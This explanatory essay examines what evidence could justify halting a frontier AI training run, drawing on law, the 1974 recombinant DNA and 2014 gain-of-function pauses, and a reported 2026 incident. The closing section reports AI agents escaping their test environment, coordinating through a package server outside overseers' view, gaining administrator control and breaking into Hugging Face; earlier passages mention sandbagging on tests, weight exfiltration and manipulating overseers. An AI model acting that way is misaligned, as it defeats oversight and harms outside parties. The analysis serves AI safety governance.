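# What evidence of danger could justify halting a frontier AI training run immediately

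## What it means to halt a training run, and what the evidence has to show

A frontier training run builds one of the most capable AI models of its day. It occupies a very large computer cluster for weeks or months, and the developer learns what the model can do only by testing it during the run and at the end. A halt is an immediate stop to the run, by the developer's own choice or on a government's order. Signs of danger may appear well before anyone can prove that the model is dangerous, and the proof may come too late to be useful. But alarming signs also often turn out to mean very little. What to do before there is proof became a practical question in 2026, when members of Congress proposed letting officials suspend training by emergency order. One of the bills, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would permit this when there is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk.

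In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) examines how the law has handled stopping escalators, chemical plants, trains and aircraft. Perez separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from three others: what can physically be stopped, who may stop it, and whose knowledge counts. The evidence question still depends on the physical one, because a sign of danger is a reason to halt training only if halting would reduce the danger.

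### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. Next comes pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

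Post-training shapes the base model for use. Some of it is further training on chosen examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers also train models as agents by having them practice tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. This changes the kind of danger a run can pose, because the model may be running commands on a computer during training, whereas in pretraining it only processes the data that engineers feed it.

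During a training run, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which developers can test while the run continues. Company policies differ on how often to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, quotes Microsoft's plan to screen models during pretraining, after pretraining, and before release. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to test quarterly, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.

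Developers often use a finished or nearly finished model internally, to write code or help with research, before any customer sees it. Outsiders know little about this internal use. Finally, the developer releases the model, either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

### What a halt stops, and what it costs

Stopping the training software stops the model from becoming more capable, but it doesn't affect copies that already exist. In reinforcement learning, it also ends whatever the model was doing in its practice environments. A saved checkpoint can still run in a test, answer requests from the company's engineers, or be stolen. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat restrictions on training, on post-training and on inference (running a trained model) as separate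 capacities. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governance has to concentrate on its use, and measures aimed at training matter less. If the developer has already published the weights, an order to the developer cannot recall them.

Within those limits, a training run is unusually easy to stop. Operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because an abrupt stop can release heat and pressure that the running process held in check. Nothing comparable happens when chips stop calculating, and hardware faults already interrupt training runs often. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of large training jobs, the failure of a single chip can bring down a whole job, which then resumes from the last saved checkpoint. *FFTrainer* (2025), which describes a system for faster recovery, estimates that a cluster with tens of thousands of chips is likely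 to break down about every three hours.

The checkpoint makes this tolerable because it preserves the model's weights and the state of the training process. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes another recovery system, reports a small-scale test with two simulated failures, based on a run of about two and a half days with a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The ordinary method took 150 seconds to restart after each failure, then had to repeat the work done since the last save. That was 18 steps, or less than a minute, for one failure and 2,366 steps, or about 82 minutes, for the other. A deliberate halt can avoid this repeated work because engineers can save a checkpoint first, which took 8.9 seconds in that run. The same principle applies to frontier models, though they are far larger and take longer to save and reload.

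A halt still loses time and leaves hardware idle. Stopping fifty thousand chips for a week loses 8.4 million chip-hours, while the developer's rivals keep working. These are most of the losses from a halt of hours or days, but a long halt can do more damage. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, as Perez recounts. An AI developer held up for half a year could lose staff, customers and its lead, and restarting from a checkpoint would not bring them back.

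### The three claims

Evidence for an immediate halt has to support three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all three. The capability claim is that the model can do serious harm, or soon will be able to if training continues. The route claim is that there is a path from that ability to actual harm. The timing claim is that the harm could happen before a normal hearing would finish.

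Developers mostly measure capability. They give a checkpoint tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. These tests sometimes understate and sometimes overstate what a model can do. A model may do better with good tools or further training, which is why OpenAI's policy treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. It may also underperform on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that do impressively in controlled tests and worse in real conditions.

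A route is harder to measure, so companies mostly write it down beforehand as a threat model, a plausible account of how a given ability would lead to catastrophe. An unreleased model has fewer routes than a released one, but some remain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for how the US government might run such a project safely, lists theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own staff, a model copying its weights to outside computers, and a model manipulating the people who oversee it. Meta's policy assesses capability and route separately. If a model appears able to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios, Meta has said it will pause development and then investigate whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe.

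The route to harm also determines whether halting training is the right response. If the danger comes from what engineers let a checkpoint do inside the company, the remedy is to cut off its access, which halting the run would not do. If the danger is theft, the remedy is better security, though a halt would keep a thief from later getting a stronger model. The case for a halt is strongest when the run itself creates the route, as when a model in reinforcement learning is acting on computers it should not be able to reach, or when a little more training would take the model past what the safeguards can contain.

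An emergency differs from an ordinary regulatory dispute in how little time there is to act. Suppose a model has two months of pretraining left, nobody is using its checkpoints, and the weights are secure. A three-week hearing would finish with time to spare, however frightening the forecast for the finished model. If the model were due to start work inside the company tomorrow, the same hearing would end after it was already in use. The deadline for acting can also fall well before the harm itself, because an order to stop training can't recover weights that have already left the company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the possibility that an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes as speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. If that is right, almost no hearing is quick enough; otherwise, the claim that there is no time for a hearing needs its own evidence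 in each case.

Existing law makes this distinction. The US workplace safety statute does not let an inspector who finds an imminent danger close a plant, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the regulator issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is not feasible. Perez concludes that courts and agencies are least equipped to handle a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

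### Three candidate bars for acting first

One possible bar is a credible indication of imminent serious harm. Taken literally, it covers all three claims, since harm cannot be imminent unless the model has both the ability and a route to cause it. But it does not specify what anyone has to observe. Real indications will usually be strong evidence for one or two of the claims, and the rest will have to be inferred. For example, logs of a model in training trying to send its weights to an outside server would be good evidence of a route and of very little time, but not of what the copy could do once it got there. This bar also tends to be met late, and a capable enough model might prevent it from being met at all. Perez points out that an AI agent, unlike a train or a reactor, can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

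A bar set at an unexpected jump in capability would be met earlier. Suppose the developer forecast that a checkpoint would solve 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 70 percent. That result supports the claim about capability, but not the claims about route and timing. Even for capability, the test has to measure something dangerous, which a test of school mathematics would not. Some jumps are also measurement errors, for instance because the test questions were in the training data. The better argument for this bar is that the developer chose its security and monitoring for a less capable model than the one it now has. This makes it easy to defend a short halt to repeat the test with new questions and check the safeguards, but a long halt also needs evidence about route and timing.

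Company policies rely heavily on evidence of capability, and use threat models to explain how that capability could lead to harm. In December 2025, by METR's count, eight of twelve published policies contained conditions for halting development. OpenAI's was among the clearer ones. If a model reached the company's "Critical" level of ability, OpenAI would stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. NVIDIA promised only to pause "when necessary", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized it for not deciding in advance what would trigger a pause. Even a precise threshold works only for dangers that somebody anticipated, so it may miss a surprising ability that no threat model covers.

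The remaining candidate is a serious incident that nobody can explain. Such an incident shows that a route to harm existed and that the model could do at least that much harm, but not whether it could do worse. It gives only indirect evidence about timing, because without knowing the cause, nobody can rule out another incident tomorrow.

Aviation offers the best precedent. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. China acted on March 11, the European regulator on March 12 and the United States on March 13. The comparison makes the case for halting a training run look somewhat stronger than it is. Regulators had two crashes of the same type of aircraft, and it was obvious that a third would kill people. An incident in a training run may be a near miss, and the fault may lie in the test software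 or a careless permission setting rather than in the AI model.

A bar of "nobody can explain it" is also weaker protection than it sounds, because people are quick to explain things. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, pressure alarms went off in the control room. The operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. This kind of bar needs a rule about what counts as an explanation, or people will accept the first plausible one and let the training run continue.

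### Burden and standard of proof

In law, the burden of proof is the duty to persuade, and the standard of proof is how persuasive the evidence has to be. Whoever carries the burden loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. When the evidence is uncertain, a training run therefore continues if an official has to show that it is dangerous, but stays stopped if the developer has to show that it is safe.

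The burden of proof can shift once a run has been halted. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior engineer halt a run immediately, with a written justification due within the hour and approval from more senior people required for each extension. To restart, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. Similarly, the 737 MAX was grounded quickly but could not return to service until regulators had specified repairs and training. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model, so under such a rule a halt that began on one engineer's suspicion could last for years.

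American law has familiar terms for how strong evidence must be. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) explains that the milder the government's intrusion, the less proof it needs. A police officer may pat down someone's outer clothing on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to make an arrest. A hunch is not enough for either. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the ones that matter here.

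*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated these terms into percentages.

| Standard | What it asks for | Judges' average | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that reasonably warrant a limited intrusion | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | 49.7% | 16.6 |
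| Preponderance of the evidence | More probable than not | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 73.4% | 10.6 |

These figures roughly describe what judges think, and courts do not apply them as cutoffs. Preponderance means more than 50 percent by definition, but the Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages. The judges also disagreed widely about the lower standards. For reasonable suspicion, the range within one standard deviation of the average ran from about 20 percent to about 65 percent, and a survey of federal judges published in 1982 had put the average at 30.9 percent. The lower standards are the most likely to matter for a brief emergency halt, so a rule requiring "reasonable suspicion" would still leave much of the threshold undecided.

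A standard of proof also has to be applied to a specific claim. Police and courts mostly apply these standards to facts about the past or present, such as whether someone is carrying a gun. A decision to halt training depends partly on the future. It may be more likely than not that a checkpoint can break into well-defended computers, while the chance that it causes a catastrophe this month is one in a hundred. And if the capability claim is 60 percent likely, and the route and timing claims are each 60 percent likely given the ones before, the probability that all three are true is only about 22 percent. The evidence would then meet a preponderance standard for each claim but not for the danger as a whole.

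## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014

In 1974, biologists held off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus or other microbe new abilities. Both acted because of harm the research might do, before it had hurt anyone. People who argue about pausing AI often cite both episodes. Enough time has passed to compare what was known when each halt began with what researchers found out later.

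### The tumor virus and the Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumors in laboratory rodents, and many strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. According to *Distillations* magazine's *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, where it alarmed the cancer researcher Robert Pollack. Pollack feared that the engineered bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into the human population. Berg was indignant but dropped the step of putting the DNA into bacteria. His group went on to join SV40 and bacterial DNA.

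One laboratory's restraint soon mattered much less, because in 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a far simpler way to join DNA and copy it inside *E. coli*. Scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials. He asked whether they had thought about the dangers of what they were planning, and many had not.

That June, participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to raise the matter with the National Academy of Sciences. The conference chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned the Academy in a letter that some of the new hybrid molecules could be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They reported no experiment showing harm and asked only for a committee to study the problem. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, according to the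 National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The group asked for a halt in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published in *Science* on July 26, 1974. Eleven scientists signed the letter, now known as the Berg letter, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass around) that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance. The second was linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers asked only for careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

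*E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The signers reasoned that a new gene placed in laboratory *E. coli* might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, with unpredictable effects. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that few relevant experiments had been done. They did not estimate how likely any of this was.

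Of the three claims that evidence for a halt has to establish, the claim about the route was the best supported in the letter. Gut bacteria do exchange genes, but nobody had shown that the weakened laboratory strain could survive in the gut long enough to do so. The capability claim was a guess, since nobody knew whether bacteria carrying tumor-virus DNA could make anyone ill. On timing, the signers could point out that several groups were already planning experiments. This evidence could not have shown that a disaster was more likely than not, and the signers did not suggest that it could. They asked for a delay until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

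Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, although many disliked it.

### Restarting before anyone had shown the work was safe

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. They had little more evidence than the signers of the letter had seven months earlier. James Watson, who had signed it and already regretted doing so, complained that they could not even measure the risks. The participants got past this problem by asking how well laboratories could contain the risks instead of arguing about their size.

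Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most work resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal risk, which required only ordinary hospital laboratory practice, to high risk, which required air locks, filtered exhaust and showers on leaving. They also proposed biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Researchers had to test that these bacteria were in fact "disarmed" before relying on them. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying toxin genes and genes from highly dangerous microbes.

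Research could therefore restart without proof of safety. The participants expected precautions to be strictest at first and to loosen or tighten as knowledge improved. They also listed questions for other scientists to answer, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this plan into binding conditions on its grants in 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. There were also three levels of biological containment. The lowest used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the stricter levels used versions of K-12 that depended on nutrients rarely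 found in nature or that sunlight and bile would kill. Laboratories had to send NIH data on how well these versions survived. Some types of experiment remained prohibited, and each permitted type had a required level of both physical and biological containment.

The first substantial evidence against the original fear concerned K-12 itself. British researchers had already fed the strain to human volunteers and found that it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where they heard about failed attempts to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from dysentery bacteria. Talbot reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. This answered the question that the Berg letter had left open, at least for the strain that most laboratories used. In December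 1978 NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely.

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led a more direct test of the fear about tumor viruses. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumors in rodents. If bacteria could deliver a working tumor virus to an animal at all, polyoma in mice ought to reveal it. Working in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the team put the complete polyoma genome into weakened K-12 bacteria. A plasmid carried the viral DNA in some experiments, and lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, carried it in others. The researchers fed this material to mice or injected them with it, then checked their blood for antibodies, which would reveal even a mild infection.

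Their results appeared in *Science* in 1979. Bacteria carrying the plasmids infected none of the mice, whether swallowed or injected. The viral DNA did infect mice once an enzyme had cut it free of the plasmid, so damage to the DNA did not explain the negative result. The one exception was that injecting lambda carrying two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end infected some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma virus itself.

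Rowe, Martin and their supporters took this to mean that cloning a virus in bacteria was safer than handling the virus itself. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in *Nature* that the exception was a warning, because it showed that recombinant DNA could infect an animal by a route the virus did not normally use. Their point about the route was fair, and a test of one virus could not cover every gene someone might clone. But the relevant comparison for policy was with the natural virus, which scientists already handled under much lighter rules.

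In January 1980, NIH reduced its restrictions again and moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In 1995, Berg and Singer said that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. By the definition used here, the 1974 halt was a false alarm. Whether it was also a mistake depends on how much harm it did and whether anyone could have known at the time that the alarm was false.

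### Ferrets, accidents and a funding pause

The argument over gain-of-function research began with better evidence of capability than Berg's group had. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people in studies of flu transmission. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations and passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, after which it reached animals in neighboring cages. Nobody could test whether the altered virus would spread among people, so that remained uncertain.

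In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to stop this work for 60 days. They did not resume it until early 2013, while governments considered new rules and a US advisory board reversed its initial view that journals should withhold the details.

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at US government laboratories. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were treated for possible exposure to anthrax after laboratory workers sent out live bacteria that they believed were dead. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. That month the CDC also disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had contaminated a mild strain with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. None of these accidents involved a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, and no one fell ill.

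On October 17 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are deadly illnesses caused by coronaviruses. The pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. Work under government contracts stopped at once. The government asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, though NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding during the pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt a study that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

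In its FAQ, the U.S. Government cited that year's laboratory accidents as its reason for reassessing the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The accidents showed that staff at some of the country's best laboratories could lose track of which microbes were alive and where they were, and any dangerous microbe might escape that way. Because they involved other work, such as handling anthrax, they were not evidence that an altered flu virus would start a pandemic. The ferret studies had already provided evidence of what such a virus could do, and the accidents added evidence that it might get out.

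The ferret experiments and the laboratory accidents did not establish how likely a pandemic was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated, from past rates of laboratory infection, that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, counting the special precautions in his own laboratory, estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Both were trying to quantify the same route to a pandemic, and they differed mainly over how much to trust the precautions, which the accidents had put in doubt.

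NIH commissioned a long risk-benefit study from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Gryphon could compare altered viruses with natural ones, but it did not calculate the absolute chance of a pandemic because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Three years of deliberation ended without a number that would have settled the matter. Discover summarized the study as concluding that some projects would be clearly necessary and others clearly too dangerous, but most would fall in between and require difficult decisions.

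The government had planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals one at a time. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them later received exemptions. Under the new procedure, scientists had to show that no equally effective but safer method could answer their question, which moved part of the burden of proof onto them. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a longtime critic, thought the rule too weak because it did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

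The exemptions to the 2014 pause show that a rule against a type of experiment can cover work that poses little of the danger the rule was meant to prevent. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs and vaccines had to adapt the virus to mice. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, but it had little to do with a human pandemic. BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* reports that Stanley Perlman, a microbiologist at the University of Iowa, received an exemption for such work in January 2015, about three months after the pause began. Controversial bird flu studies, which were much closer to the concern that prompted the pause, stayed blocked.

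President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025 started a third halt. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy, and ended such funding entirely in China, Iran and other countries the administration judged to have inadequate oversight. The 2014 pause had applied to three kinds of virus, but the order covered any infectious agent or toxin, and counted results such as resistance to treatment as well as greater transmissibility. By that summer NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis, a disease whose researchers routinely study drug resistance. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for the new policy. The White House presented the order partly as a response to the possibility that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, but the origin of the pandemic remains disputed.

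### What the critics said

Watson called the 1974 moratorium a "silly emotional response", and within a few years Berg partly agreed with him about the danger. Distillations reports that in February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of the moratorium letter, which he never published. In it, he noted that more than 250 studies had given no indication of harm.

The signers could not have known this in 1974, which is the usual reply to Watson, but the same excuse would cover almost any halt. A better defense is that their fear was specific enough to be proved wrong. They had named a bacterium, a way for genes to spread and the kinds of genes that worried them, so other scientists could feed K-12 to volunteers or put polyoma into mice. If the letter had warned only of unforeseeable consequences, no experiment could have tested the warning, and there would have been no obvious point at which to relax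 the rules.

Until 1978, the lack of accidents might have meant that the precautions were working. That explanation became much harder to believe after NIH removed most of the precautions and there were still no accidents.

The halts set back research, though supporters and opponents have disagreed about how to count the loss. At a meeting at Asilomar in 1973, before the moratorium, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would take money and time from cancer research, and that scientists who believed in curing cancer should accept some risk to themselves. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes his speech at length. His argument is good when applied to laboratory volunteers, but weaker when applied to the public, who had not agreed to take any risk.

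The 1974 delay was fairly short. David Baltimore, one of the signers, put aside his polio work that used the technique, but most experiments could resume after seven months if the laboratory had the right equipment. The gain-of-function pause set some researchers back much more. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Francis Collins, then director of NIH, as saying that the 11 studies without exemptions were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended. Lipsitch saw little to regret in that because he thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. Collins thought they helped scientists understand and counter fast-changing viruses. The two men disagreed about the value of the research as much as about its danger, so better evidence of danger alone would not have resolved their disagreement.

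A third complaint was that scientists had set their own terms. On the last evening of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, the law professor Alex Capron told the participants that weighing the risks and benefits of their experiments was a social decision that they were not competent to make alone. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) also pointed to the scientists' grants. At the start of 1977, Harvard researchers held about $529,000 in NIH money for recombinant DNA work, and Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million. The radical group Science for the People argued that experts' estimates of risk and benefit depended partly on their politics and material interests.

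Berg and Singer answer that the Asilomar organizers deliberately left ethical questions off the agenda because time was short and the danger to health seemed more urgent. That doesn't explain their choice of participants. The conflict of interest is a serious reason to doubt scientists who say their own work is safe, but much less reason to doubt them when they say it may be dangerous. The signers of the Berg letter were asking to stop experiments they badly wanted to do. They therefore deserved more trust when they called for the halt than when they decided how to end it.

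Outsiders eventually reviewed the second decision. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, called for a moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. Talbot notes that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. People with no grants at stake had largely accepted the scientists' rules, though this does not prove that the scientists were right. NIH later broadened its own advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists. After 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as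 law, ethics or public health.

### Whether the precedents carry over to AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *Distillations*, sees the same uncertainty in today's arguments about AI that surrounded recombinant DNA before the science was settled. The uncertainty is similar, but the conditions that made it reasonable to stop then on so little evidence are only partly present for AI.

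The biology pauses most resemble a possible AI pause in the number of organizations involved. Only a handful of developers can carry out a frontier training run, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that could join DNA in 1974. But the biologists mostly relied on public grants, and their incomes did not depend on selling what they made. At the time of the Asilomar conference, the technique had no practical applications. Once it did, control became harder. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none of them, so the NIH guidelines remained voluntary for private companies. The 2014 pause also covered only government funding, and Lipsitch wanted to extend it to private research. Like those companies, most AI developers do not depend on public grants, so officials could not stop their work by withholding them.

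Delay also did little harm in 1974. The signers asked colleagues not to start certain experiments, and the DNA would be no harder to join the following spring. Everyone stopped together, so nobody fell far behind a rival. A developer that halts alone may fall far behind, as Anthropic risked doing when it delayed a training run in late 2026 without an incident prompting it. The 1974 reasoning therefore applies well to a halt of a few days, but much less well to one of six months. The gain-of-function pause also shows that a halt can last three times as long as planned when it ends only once officials agree on a policy.

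Recombinant DNA differs from frontier AI most in what researchers could test. Most laboratories used the same strain of *E. coli*, K-12, so experiments in a few places settled a question for all of them. The strain also could not detect an experiment and behave differently. Because it stayed the same while people studied it, recombinant DNA became less worrying as the evidence accumulated. AI developers can test their safeguards too, and they can build deliberately difficult trials much as Rowe and Martin did. But a model may recognize a test, and it changes throughout the training run, so a result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next, which can do more. Its developer therefore has to keep repeating the tests.

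## The Hugging Face breach: harm from models that had not been released

Testing a model can cause harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. One was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards.

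On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events. The same day, METR published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of what the agents (copies of a model working on tasks with tools) did and wrote. They looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier warnings, the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI is therefore almost the only source on what its staff knew and decided. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

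### What one team saw in May

The first signs appeared on May 8, when an agent in a reinforcement learning run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent in another run, also missing a file, left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and answered them, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By May 26, some agents had used the server to reach the internet.

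OpenAI worked out most of this afterwards. At the time, around May 26, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not name the team or say whom the team told.

As far as that team knew, the agents were looking for missing files and had harmed nobody, so this was not a credible indication of imminent serious harm. Nobody had measured a jump in capability either. The observation came closer to the bar of a serious incident that nobody can explain, because agents had crossed a boundary and nobody had worked out how many had done it or what else they could reach. But it was easy to take for something minor, because reward hacking is common in training and OpenAI says the vast majority of it consists of shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. A pause of a day or two to trace the notes would have been easy to defend,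 but the evidence did not support a long one.

Some harm to outsiders had already begun. Also on May 26, agents that did have internet access, in a separate research project, used strangers' exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack and did not report that anyone noticed it at the time.

Continuing to train did harm that was hard to see in May. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The model, which later led the attack on Hugging Face, trained with access to the package server and could benefit from messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs behind the model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment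 more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Holding that run until engineers had secured the server might have kept training from reinforcing the behavior.

### The alert of June 27

On June 26, agents in a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package server. In this test, a model must break into a piece of software by using one specified flaw. The next day, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.

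OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, but there is a case for the decision. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan from it looks less alarming than the same scan from a spreadsheet task. The responders had also found the source, and nothing they had seen reached beyond OpenAI. Ignoring the alert would look more reasonable if many similar alerts had proved harmless, but OpenAI did not report how many had.

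Even so, the decision looks weak given what the responders knew that day. The test was meant to run in isolation, and they had just learned that it didn't. They knew where the activity came from but apparently not how far it had gone. The agents had held administrator control since the previous evening. The alert was good evidence of a route out of the test environment and fair evidence of capability, but it showed little about timing, so it did not meet the standard for imminent serious harm. Whether it counted as an unexplained incident depends on what counts as an explanation. The on-call staff accepted knowing which test was responsible as a sufficient explanation, much as the operators at La Porte accepted a familiar fault in the pipes.

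Stopping ExploitGym would also have caused little disruption, because it would have delayed a measurement of a model without interrupting training. Instead, the agents kept control of the server for another week and ran their own commands on it.

### The restart of July 7

Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity knocked the server out. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and concluded that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had let the agents in. A rebuilt server was running by July 6, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

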